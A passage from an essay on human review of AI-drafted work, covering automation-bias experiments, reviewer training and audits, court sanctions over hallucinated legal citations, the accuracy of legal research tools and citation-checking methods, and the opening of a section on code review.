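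People also have to check the errors the machine flags. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes, or 83%. In a separate test, the system caught 60% of 90 planted errors. Confirming flags takes much less work than reading everything. If 100 of 10,000 drafts contain errors, an AI reviewer that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the correct drafts would send a person only 169 drafts.

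But a person who sees only flagged drafts never learns what the AI reviewer missed. The 70% above comes from errors planted in scientific papers, and the rate could be much lower for a firm's own drafts, particularly if the same company made both the drafting model and the reviewer. Before the firm stops having people read a class of drafts, it has to audit a random sample of those the AI reviewer passed, and repeat the audit whenever the drafting or reviewing model changes.

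If people still read every draft, they may do better without seeing what the machine found. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot marked 95% of the defects correctly and missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and said they had tried hard, so neither a record of what they had looked at nor their own reports of effort would have revealed the difference.

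## Training reviewers and keeping their skills

The students who missed defects after the robot's inspection said they had tried hard, so asking reviewers to try harder probably won't help much. Training might help, and some law firms have ordered it after courts sanctioned them for invented citations. To find out whether it works, a firm has to measure how its reviewers perform afterwards, including how often they object to correct work, because training may only make them object more often without making them better at spotting errors.

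### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review, separates three outcomes that researchers often mix up. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification means checking it against another source, and reliance means letting it affect a decision. An analyst can doubt a revenue figure without opening the company's filing, open the filing but read the wrong column, or find the right figure but leave the draft unchanged. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's main table measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism.

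Training can change people's attitudes without changing how they respond to errors. In one study in the review, a lesson about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false AI-written statements. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions. That is a sensible lesson, but the main outcome was what people intended to do, not whether they would notice a wrong answer.

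General warnings do even less. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 medical students diagnose three written cases, then showed them feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The students also rejected most of the advice, so a warning had little room to help. The result is still discouraging for anyone who relies on a small-print warning under a chat window.

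Directly telling people to be sceptical worked no better in two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from their research centre TRR 318, reports that participants told to question every piece of advice used it much as other participants did, and tended to do slightly worse at the task.

### Catching errors or rejecting everything

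*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why false alarms, or rejections of correct advice, matter when judging whether people use AI well. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those cases the advice was correct. They caught about 39% of the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the correct advice. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it but did not detectably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

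People can still over-rely on AI after training. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian high-school students either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then decided whether to accept each of ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles. Half of the solutions were wrong.

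A longer course with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, small groups predicted whether an instruction to an AI would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the instruction. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with an AI's help. Each problem came with a suggested instruction, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

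| Training | Poor items rejected | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction only | 44% | 19% |
| Longer text about ChatGPT | 51% | 37% |
| No workshop | 33% | 21% |
| Two-hour workshop | 49% | 26% |

The first two rows show ChatGPT's solutions, and the last two show suggested instructions. The longer text significantly increased rejections only for correct solutions. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, students who read it made the right choice about 57% of the time, against 62% for the others. The study had so few students that the text could still have helped somewhat with wrong solutions, but it clearly wasn't an easy fix.

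The workshop, by contrast, significantly increased only the rejection of poor instructions. The difference between its effects on poor and good instructions could be chance, so this alone doesn't prove that pupils became more discerning. Workshop pupils' judgments of the AI's answers are better evidence, because they tracked the quality of the instructions more closely than other pupils' judgments did. Workshop pupils also asked a follow-up question after 59% of the poor instructions they accepted, compared with 28% for the others.

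The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so some of the difference may not be due to training. Even so, a workshop in which people practise judging outputs looks more promising than a text. Pupils' own ratings of their attitudes to AI and their thinking habits did not reliably predict what they did, so a questionnaire at the end of a course is a poor way to find out whether the course worked.

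### Learning from failures

Skitka's cockpit experiment with individuals and pairs compared three briefings. One group was told that they *could* check the automated aid's instructions, and another that they *must*. A third was also told to check, and was taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

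Participants who could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those given the explanation of typical errors followed 2.59. The explanation therefore cut commission errors by about a third, but these participants still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Experiencing an aid's failures in training, beyond being told they can happen, can reduce omission errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. During training, all the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten training faults, and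 the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody overlooked the misses. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly during training.

All the students then used the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and failed to report the tenth. Of those who had only heard about failures, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The group that had experienced failures had also looked up about a third more information while the aid reported no problem. The percentages come from about ten people per group, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

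The training made almost no difference when the aid failed in a different way, by misdiagnosing a fault near the end. Across the groups, 74% of the students followed its recommendation. Most of these students had not looked up everything they needed to check the diagnosis, but about a fifth had and still carried out the wrong repair.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same research group that produced the opposite pattern. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard about them, but they did not look for more problems while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a system fails without learning that the whole system needs watching.

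Training for AI drafts should cover each kind of error that matters, ideally with examples from the firm's own audits, mixed with correct drafts so that reviewers also learn when not to object. Descriptions of typical errors can help too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a study in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail improved their detection of errors in three kinds of task. These descriptions should be specific, such as "this system sometimes copies last year's figures" rather than "this system makes mistakes", so that reviewers know what to check.

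Both the briefing and the experienced failures reduced some errors, so training is useful, but it doesn't make people immune to automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which the problem remained among doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. All of them had the training, so the trial didn't measure how much it helped.

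It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. A reviewer who then sees only correct drafts for six months may well go back to her old habits.

### Telling reviewers what they missed

The students who had only heard about failures caught up quickly. When the aid failed to report another fault, 22% of them missed it, about the same as in the experienced group. They seem to have learned as much from one failure on the job as the others had from training, presumably because they saw the spacecraft's readings go badly wrong.

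A reviewer who approves a wrong revenue figure rarely finds out. In the firm with 10,000 outputs a year, she could learn of only two or three of her 30 misses, but of nearly all 99 of her false alarms, because somebody has to sort those out and will usually tell her. As a result, she will probably learn to object less often.

Audits can correct the imbalance, but only if the firm pools the results from several reviewers. If it audits 5% of the outputs she approves, it will find one or two of her misses a year. Across ten such reviewers, it would find about 15. That is enough for a regular discussion of what each error looked like and which check would have exposed it, and the firm can plant errors to provide more examples.

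Giving a reviewer feedback on every correct approval would mostly remind her how rare errors are. It makes more sense to report only her misses and false alarms, and to report them together so that she can see the trade-off between them.

Feedback should also continue after the AI system improves. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, people trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, but their trust didn't fully recover when the advice got better again. Reviewers who remember a bad model may keep objecting to a good one. A fresh audit gives them a better basis for judging it.

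### What reviewers are accountable for

In an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What an office measures therefore matters, because recording only drafts per hour makes reviewers accountable for speed.

Results with professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Perhaps professional pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can't add much to that feeling.

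Paying people for accuracy also helps only partly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 study in which people answered hard questions, some with help from a model that was usually wrong. Without AI, they were right 27% of the time. With it, they were right 9% of the time, or 16% if they were paid for accuracy, so payment recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy. The model was far worse than a good drafting system, but the experiment shows that people can still follow bad advice when they are paid to be right.

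A bonus for each error caught would be a mistake, because the easiest way to earn it is to object more. Any reward should also count false alarms, weighted by what each costs the firm. It should probably go to a team, since one reviewer's results depend too much on luck.

### Keeping the skill to work without AI

General advice about AI can't replace knowledge of the work itself. When the students in Puppart and Aru's experiment rejected a wrong solution from ChatGPT, they had to solve the maths puzzle themselves, and only 32% of their answers were right, little better than guessing.

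*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the AI's rating was right, the least experienced group rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. A hospital that looked only at cases the AI got right would hardly notice the difference between its least and most experienced radiologists.

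If routine use of AI erodes that expertise, reviewers will get worse at their job while their everyday results still look fine. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

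That would be an alarmingly fast loss of skill, but a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Chance also makes the size of the drop uncertain, from under two percentage points to over ten. The study didn't test whether the doctors would regain their skill with practice.

Experiments on learning have had similar results. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people got better at spotting false items while an AI helped them, but their accuracy without help declined over four weeks. Some of the decline appeared immediately after they had used the AI, so tiredness or short-term dependence may partly explain it. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* found that students who used ChatGPT without restrictions while studying remembered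 less in the long term.

A firm needs people who can find the right column in a filing or notice what a contract summary leaves out, and juniors who have only ever approved AI drafts may never learn to do either. The firm doesn't have to preserve every skill that AI replaces, however. Reviewers can check the figures in a table without practising how to format one by hand.

One remedy is to withhold automation on selected jobs so that junior staff learn to recognise patterns themselves. The consultant Craig Stirk recommends this in *How technology can impede judgement* (2026), published by ICAEW, a British accountants' institute. He also suggests showing staff why a system flagged an item, so that they learn from the flag. This is professional advice rather than the result of a trial, but it should take little effort to try.

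The exercise would probably teach more if the junior then compared her work with an AI draft of the same job. She would see what she and the AI had each missed, including omissions she might never notice by reading the AI's draft alone. A senior colleague should settle the differences, since the junior may otherwise assume the AI was right. Repeating the exercise every few months would also give the firm a record of whether her unaided work is getting better or worse.

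### Rotation and designated sceptics

Two other common suggestions are to rotate reviewers and to appoint someone to argue against the AI. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence about both.

Rotating reviewers between tasks during the day may relieve boredom, but it doesn't make errors any more common. Moving a reviewer to another kind of document every few months would interrupt her long run of correct drafts from one system, but she would know less about the errors to expect. Rotating reviewers between reviewing, auditing and unaided drafting might be more useful. Auditors have to work closely with the sources, and they see the errors that other reviewers missed.

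A designated sceptic is more likely to help if she has a specific task, such as tracing the three most consequential claims in a draft to their sources before she sees the reviewer's comments. A general instruction to question everything didn't help in Peters and Scharlau's study, and neither did a second crew member in Skitka's cockpit study. The sceptic must also be free to report that she found nothing wrong. If 1% of drafts are wrong and she has to object to every one, at least 99% of her objections will be mistaken, and her colleagues will soon ignore her.

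A firm can test either idea, or a new training course, on its own staff by trying it with a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 85% takes about 120 planted errors per group. With five reviewers in each group and two planted errors per reviewer a day, the test takes 12 working days. One unusually good reviewer can distort the comparison in groups this small, so the firm should also test everyone beforehand, and count false alarms both times.

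## Legal research and court filings

Court records show in unusual detail how checks on AI output fail. When a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge may order the lawyers to explain. Their answers, which usually become public, describe who read the draft, what rules the firm had and which checks nobody did. Several of the firms involved already required lawyers to verify AI output.

Lawyers verify a brief's citations with a *cite check*, in which someone looks up every case, makes sure no later decision has overturned it, compares each quotation with the original, and reads enough of the case to see whether it supports the argument.

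### Gordon Rees and its written policy

Gordon Rees, a large US law firm, adopted an AI policy in June 2023 that required lawyers to verify AI-prepared material before using it outside the firm. In July 2025, one of its lawyers filed a motion in a hospital's bankruptcy that contained nonexistent citations, false quotations and real cases that didn't support her argument. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025), the firm issued an updated policy the next day, unaware of the motion.

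The lawyer usually checked citations on Westlaw, a legal database, but didn't this time. She had little bankruptcy experience and little time, and she didn't consult the firm's bankruptcy group. She first told the judge that nobody had used AI, then admitted she had known that someone had. Lawyers for the hospital and its lender listed the false citations, and the judge, who already distrusted her earlier filings, checked the motion himself. The firm's management learned of the false citations from the court's order, a week after the opponents had objected.

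Gordon Rees paid the opponents' full legal fees of $55,721.20 and searched for other errors. Its IT department listed the roughly 2,700 documents that the lawyer had prepared at the firm, and a partner checked the court filings that contained legal citations. In its response to the court, Gordon Rees (2025) reported one other suspect filing, in a Georgia case that somebody had already brought to management's attention.

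The same response describes *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which another firm searched two years of federal filings by the lawyers involved and found no further false citations. Both results suggest that these lawyers usually checked their work but occasionally didn't, so a clean record is a poor guide to who will fail next. Neither search could show how often the firm's other lawyers skip the check, because each covered only people already in trouble. Checking a random sample of briefs from the whole firm would have given some idea.

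In September 2025, Gordon Rees adopted a rule that lawyers must check every pleading in full, including whether the citations "reflect what the cases actually say". The duty is non-delegable, but a lawyer can meet it by confirming that a colleague on the case has done the check. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, as long as the lawyer doesn't just assume the check was done.

The court did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps before and after the motion. The judge identified only one gap. The firm had no record of the lawyer acknowledging either version of the AI policy, so he ordered it to collect an acknowledgment from every lawyer. I doubt a signed acknowledgment would have prevented the motion, because the lawyer already knew she was supposed to check citations. She said at the first hearing that she hadn't checked them as well as she should have.

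It is unclear whether the new rule has worked. In December 2025, a judge in another case warned Gordon Rees lawyers not to file AI-hallucinated citations, though the brief in that case may predate the rule. In 2026, opponents in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* accused the firm of inventing quotations and reversing the holdings of real cases, according to Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations*. They said the same partner had handled both cases, but didn't explicitly blame AI. No ruling on the accusation appears to have been reported.

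### Sullivan & Cromwell and its tracked training

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, did much more than collect acknowledgments. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished them. It taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". In April 2026, the firm nevertheless filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI errors.

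A Sullivan & Cromwell partner explained in a letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy and that its ordinary citation review had missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

Sullivan & Cromwell's letter lists 42 corrections, 21 to the motion and 21 to five other documents in the same case. The firm believed that none of the errors in the other five documents came from AI. Those errors include wrong paragraph numbers, a misquoted procedural rule and incorrect titles of human rights reports. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* incorrectly attributes all 42 corrections to the motion.

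Most of those 21 errors are trivial, but they show that the firm's review was also missing ordinary human mistakes. An audit of finished filings could have revealed this before anyone at the firm used AI. A firm that plans to rely on its existing review to catch AI errors should first check how well that review catches human ones.

### Five signatures and no cite check

Five lawyers in a patent case signed two briefs containing false legal authority from ChatGPT. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026) sets out what each of them had done.

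| Lawyer | Work on the two briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Drafted the faulty parts with ChatGPT and didn't check its citations | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Didn't read either brief | $3,000 |
| Senior counsel | Didn't read either brief | $3,000 |
| Associate | Drafted other parts, added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes | None |
| Local counsel | Read both briefs in full but did no cite check | $1,000 |

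The local lawyer came closest to a real review. He received the drafts on the day they were due, read them and understood the arguments, but did not check the citations because none drew his attention. Earlier in the case, he had noticed an incomplete citation in another draft, looked up the original and corrected it. He could evidently spot visible errors in a citation, but ChatGPT's citations looked correct.

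The associate had little chance of stopping the filing. His superiors had not asked him to review the substance of the draft, and a junior lawyer could not easily challenge an author with thirty more years of experience in patent law. Under the court's rules, however, everyone who signs a brief is responsible for making a reasonable inquiry into the law it cites. The court publicly admonished him but imposed no further penalty.

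The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI, but the ban didn't cover outside co-counsel. The judge ordered the firm to adopt checking procedures, because a ban without training, enforcement or verification offered little assurance. A ban on using AI for research can also miss other uses. According to Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations*, a lawyer who used Microsoft Copilot only to polish his wording said he hadn't known it had added cases. Firms should therefore cite-check every brief, whether or not anyone believes AI helped write it.

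Having colleagues review a brief is not enough if nobody is responsible for checking the cases it cites. In an Illinois case, a partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but lead counsel said he didn't consider checking cases part of his final review. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that in December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafting partner $10,000. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), another court said that a supervising lawyer should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

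A successful check can become worthless if the draft changes afterwards. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk caught false quotations in his first draft. He asked Claude, the AI model that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. After AI has corrected a draft, somebody has to check at least every passage that changed. Comparing the two versions with software is a safer way to find those passages than asking the AI what it changed.

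### From invented cases to false quotations

In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Looking up the case names in a legal database would have shown that the decisions didn't exist.

In *Lexos*, the faulty passages cited eleven different cases, ten of which were real. The judge sorted the errors into eleven groups, including false quotations, an incorrect reference and real cases cited for principles they didn't support. The next table shows how many of those groups each level of checking would have revealed, assuming the checker made no mistakes.

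| Check | Groups of errors revealed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Look up each case by its citation | 2 |
| Also search the case for the quoted words | 9 |
| Also read the case to see whether it supports the argument | 11 |

A firm that only looked up the cases would have found the invented one and the one with the wrong reference. It could have removed both and still filed a brief containing most of the original errors.

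Something similar seems to have happened in the Illinois case. Lead counsel argued that only one of the 58 cases cited in the brief was false. The opponents then identified 14 instances where a cited case did not support what the brief said, including invented quotations and holdings. Lead counsel had apparently counted only fictitious cases, not real ones that the brief misdescribed.

Fabricated quotations can also be attributed to legislation. In *Cork v. Smith* (2026), an English judge asked the international firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. The firm replied with what looked like a quotation from a real insolvency rule, but the judge found no such power in the rule, according to Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers*. The firm then said the wording summarised several parts of the rules. A legal database would have confirmed that the rule existed,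 so only someone who read the rule could have found the error.

Smaller details of a citation can be wrong even when the source is right. In May 2025, Latham & Watkins told a California court that it had asked Claude to format a reference to an academic article. The link, journal and year were correct, but Claude had supplied the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual cite check missed the mistake. A checker who opened the link would have found a real article that supported the claim, and could easily have stopped without comparing the title and authors.

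These examples suggest that false quotations and misdescribed sources now make up a larger share of the errors, but a handful of prominent cases can't show how much larger. One likely reason is that newer AI tools search for real sources before answering. Another is that firms now check whether cited cases exist, which catches invented cases but not false quotations or misdescribed sources. If so, a firm may see fewer invented cases each year while its lawyers still file briefs that misstate the law.

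### What the hallucination database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known record of such cases. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and by June he had about 1,600 from 35 countries.

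These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin also counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His list therefore leaves out errors that a firm caught before filing, that nobody noticed, or that the parties resolved privately.

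Most of the entries involve people representing themselves. As of June 2, nearly 600 involved lawyers, according to Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault?*. That count is compatible with very different error rates. If lawyers had filed a million AI-assisted documents and courts had identified half of the bad ones, about 0.12% would have been bad. If lawyers had filed only 100,000 and courts had identified a tenth of the bad ones, the figure would be 6%.

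The fast growth is hard to interpret for the same reason. More lawyers may be using AI, judges and opponents may have become better at spotting its mistakes, or courts may be writing about the problem more often. Volunteers report many of the cases, so the total also depends partly on how many people know about the database.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a case. In June, Charlotin listed 59 from Britain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 that October, but his count includes both suspected and confirmed cases. The difference comes partly from the later date and partly from the broader definition.

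The known cases are poor evidence of how reliably opponents catch bad citations, because many came to light when an opponent checked, and the record leaves out cases in which the opponent didn't. Lawyers who don't check their own citations may not check the other side's either. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a contract dispute for failing to verify their authorities, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports.

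### How accurate the research tools are

Many lawyers use specialised tools that search a library of real legal documents and have a language model answer from the results. This makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread the documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the best-known test, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or if its source didn't support it, so an answer that linked to a real case could still count as one.

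Magesh and colleagues published their results in a journal in 2025 but ran the tests in 2024, on products that have since changed. The figures now mainly show that a tool can link every answer to a real document and still be wrong.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 questions. The four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The AI systems were right about 80% of the time, but the overall score also counted the quality of sources, on which the legal products did better than ChatGPT. The two largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, weren't in the comparison.

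AI research should be checked before it is filed, even though a firm could reasonably conclude from this test that it was already as good as a lawyer's, or better. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a lawyer who reads the cited cases will soon find errors. The danger is greater in a brief with dozens of citations, nearly all of them correct, because a reviewer may check several, find nothing wrong, and stop.

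Newer models are probably more accurate, but the error rate on test questions would still differ from the rate in a firm's own briefs. The test questions were also neutral, whereas in *Lexos* the lawyer asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law. A tool that does well on neutral questions could do much worse when a lawyer asks it to support a conclusion for which there is little or no authority.

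Charlotin's data can't show which tools are safest. The Straits Times notes that most of his cases involve general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and suggests that specialised legal tools may therefore be more reliable. They may well be, but ChatGPT also has far more users, particularly among people without a lawyer. A fair comparison would need the number of filings prepared with each tool.

### Citation checkers and court certificates

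At five minutes per citation, checking the 58 citations in the Illinois brief would take nearly five hours and cost $1,450 at $300 an hour. Gordon Rees paid $55,721.20 in opponents' fees for its cite-checking failure. If those fees were the only harm, a full check would pay for itself only if more than one in 38 unchecked briefs led to a bill of that size. The full harm is much greater, because it includes damage to the client, a partner's time spent searching old files and possibly a lawyer's career. Still, the calculation may help explain why a busy lawyer with a good record is tempted to skip the check.

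Software can do the easier parts almost for free. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) mentions RealityCheck, a tool from the company BriefCatch, and Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan. Such programs can look up every citation, and those with access to the full text of cases can also search for each quotation. Done perfectly, those two steps would have revealed nine of the eleven groups of errors in *Lexos*.

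A language model can also judge whether a case supports the argument, but it may misread the case in the same way as the model that wrote the draft. It makes sense to run the fixed checks on every brief and save the lawyers' time for reading the cases, starting with those the argument depends on. An automated lookup will also raise some false alarms, for example when a real decision is missing from its database.

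Above the Law still recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check them line by line, and that a more senior colleague then do the same. Reading the important cases twice may be worthwhile, but looking up cases and searching for quotations by hand seems a poor use of either lawyer's time.

A firm should test any checker before relying on it. The false citations listed in court orders make good planted errors, because real lawyers missed them. The firm could put fifty of them into old briefs it has already checked carefully, along with plenty of correct citations, then count the misses and false alarms. It should report invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed holdings separately, since a tool could catch every invented case and miss most of the misdescribed holdings.

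Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked their filings. A 2024 order from the federal court for the Western District of North Carolina requires a statement that a lawyer or paralegal has checked every citation, including whether the authority supports the proposition it is cited for. According to UNC Law Library, one US state changed its rules in 2026 to require verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this narrower wording as covering only the name, number and quotation.

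The main objection to these certificates is that lawyers already make the same promise. Under the federal rules, a signature on a brief certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a separate AI certificate in 2023 and dropped it the following year. In *Lexos*, five people had given the existing certification, but no one had made the inquiry. An AI certificate might have reminded one of them to check, but they could also have signed it out of habit.

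I would ask for evidence of the check instead. For each citation, the checker could record the page and copy the sentence that supports the argument. Nobody can do that honestly without opening the case, and a colleague can verify a few entries in minutes. The firm could keep the record internally to avoid revealing its legal strategy or giving the court more to read. Lawyers should not have AI fill in the record, because it might invent the supporting sentence too.

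### Sampling discarded documents

Lawyers already use a statistical audit in another part of their work. In a large US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents, which it may have to find among hundreds of thousands. Software ranks the documents by how relevant they appear, and people read only those near the top. To check what this process missed, a lawyer runs an *elusion test*, reading a random sample of the unread documents and counting how many are relevant.

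Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. Its lawyers review the 100,000 that the software ranks highest and find 40,000 relevant ones. They then read a random 2,000 of the 400,000 discarded documents, and 20 turn out to be relevant. The elusion rate is 20/2,000, or 1%, which implies that about 4,000 relevant documents remain in the discarded pile. The share of relevant documents found, which lawyers call *recall*, is therefore

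40,000 / (40,000 + 4,000) = 91%

Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is probably between 87% and 94%.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion rate would still imply 4,000 missed ones, and recall would be 33%. Likewise, a firm that finds few errors in its approved briefs may have good reviewers, or its drafts may have had few errors to begin with.

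The test can also cover human decisions. In a 2018 antitrust case about chicken prices, the court adopted a protocol designed by Maura Grossman, an expert in document review. For a software-assisted search, the protocol called for a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer familiar with the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Sampling all three groups shows whether the software or the reviewers are missing relevant documents, and hiding the groups keeps the lawyer from just agreeing with the earlier decision.

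Parties often negotiate such tests because neither side wants to rely on the other's search without checking it. Parties face less pressure to audit citations, since opponents can look them up. Neither Gordon Rees nor Sullivan & Cromwell included a random audit of finished briefs among the measures it reported to the court.

A firm could easily start such an audit by picking one citation at random from each of 300 filed briefs and having a lawyer who hadn't worked on the case read the source. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 hours. If all 300 were correct, the rule of three would put the share of bad citations below about 1%.

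That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a brief contains many citations. If 1% of citations were bad and errors were independent, about 44% of briefs with 58 citations would contain at least one bad citation. The firm should therefore also audit some briefs in full. Finding no bad citations in sixty briefs would suggest that fewer than about 5% of the firm's briefs contain one. At five minutes per citation, checking sixty briefs as long as the Illinois one would take about 290 hours.

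## Software development

Programmers had several layers of checks on their work long before AI wrote any of it. A programmer proposes a change to the shared code in a *pull request*. *Automated tests* then run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. In *code review*, a colleague reads the change, comments on it and approves it before the company merges it into the shared code. Many companies then use a *staged release*, which gives the new version to a small share of users first.

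Unlike law firms checking a brief, software companies can run automated tests on code and release it to a small share of users first. They also log every change, comment and approval, so researchers can measure what happens to review when AI starts writing the code.

### More code for the same reviewers

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a study in which Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton compared 655 firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and the number of reviewer comments per change by 38.6%. Firms seem to have coped by moving people from writing code to checking it, since Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%.

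Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers at these firms may have kept up. But the data came from a company that sells engineering analytics, and Woodruff suspects its customers are more disciplined than most. The data also don't include outages.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes, AI reviewed more of the changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

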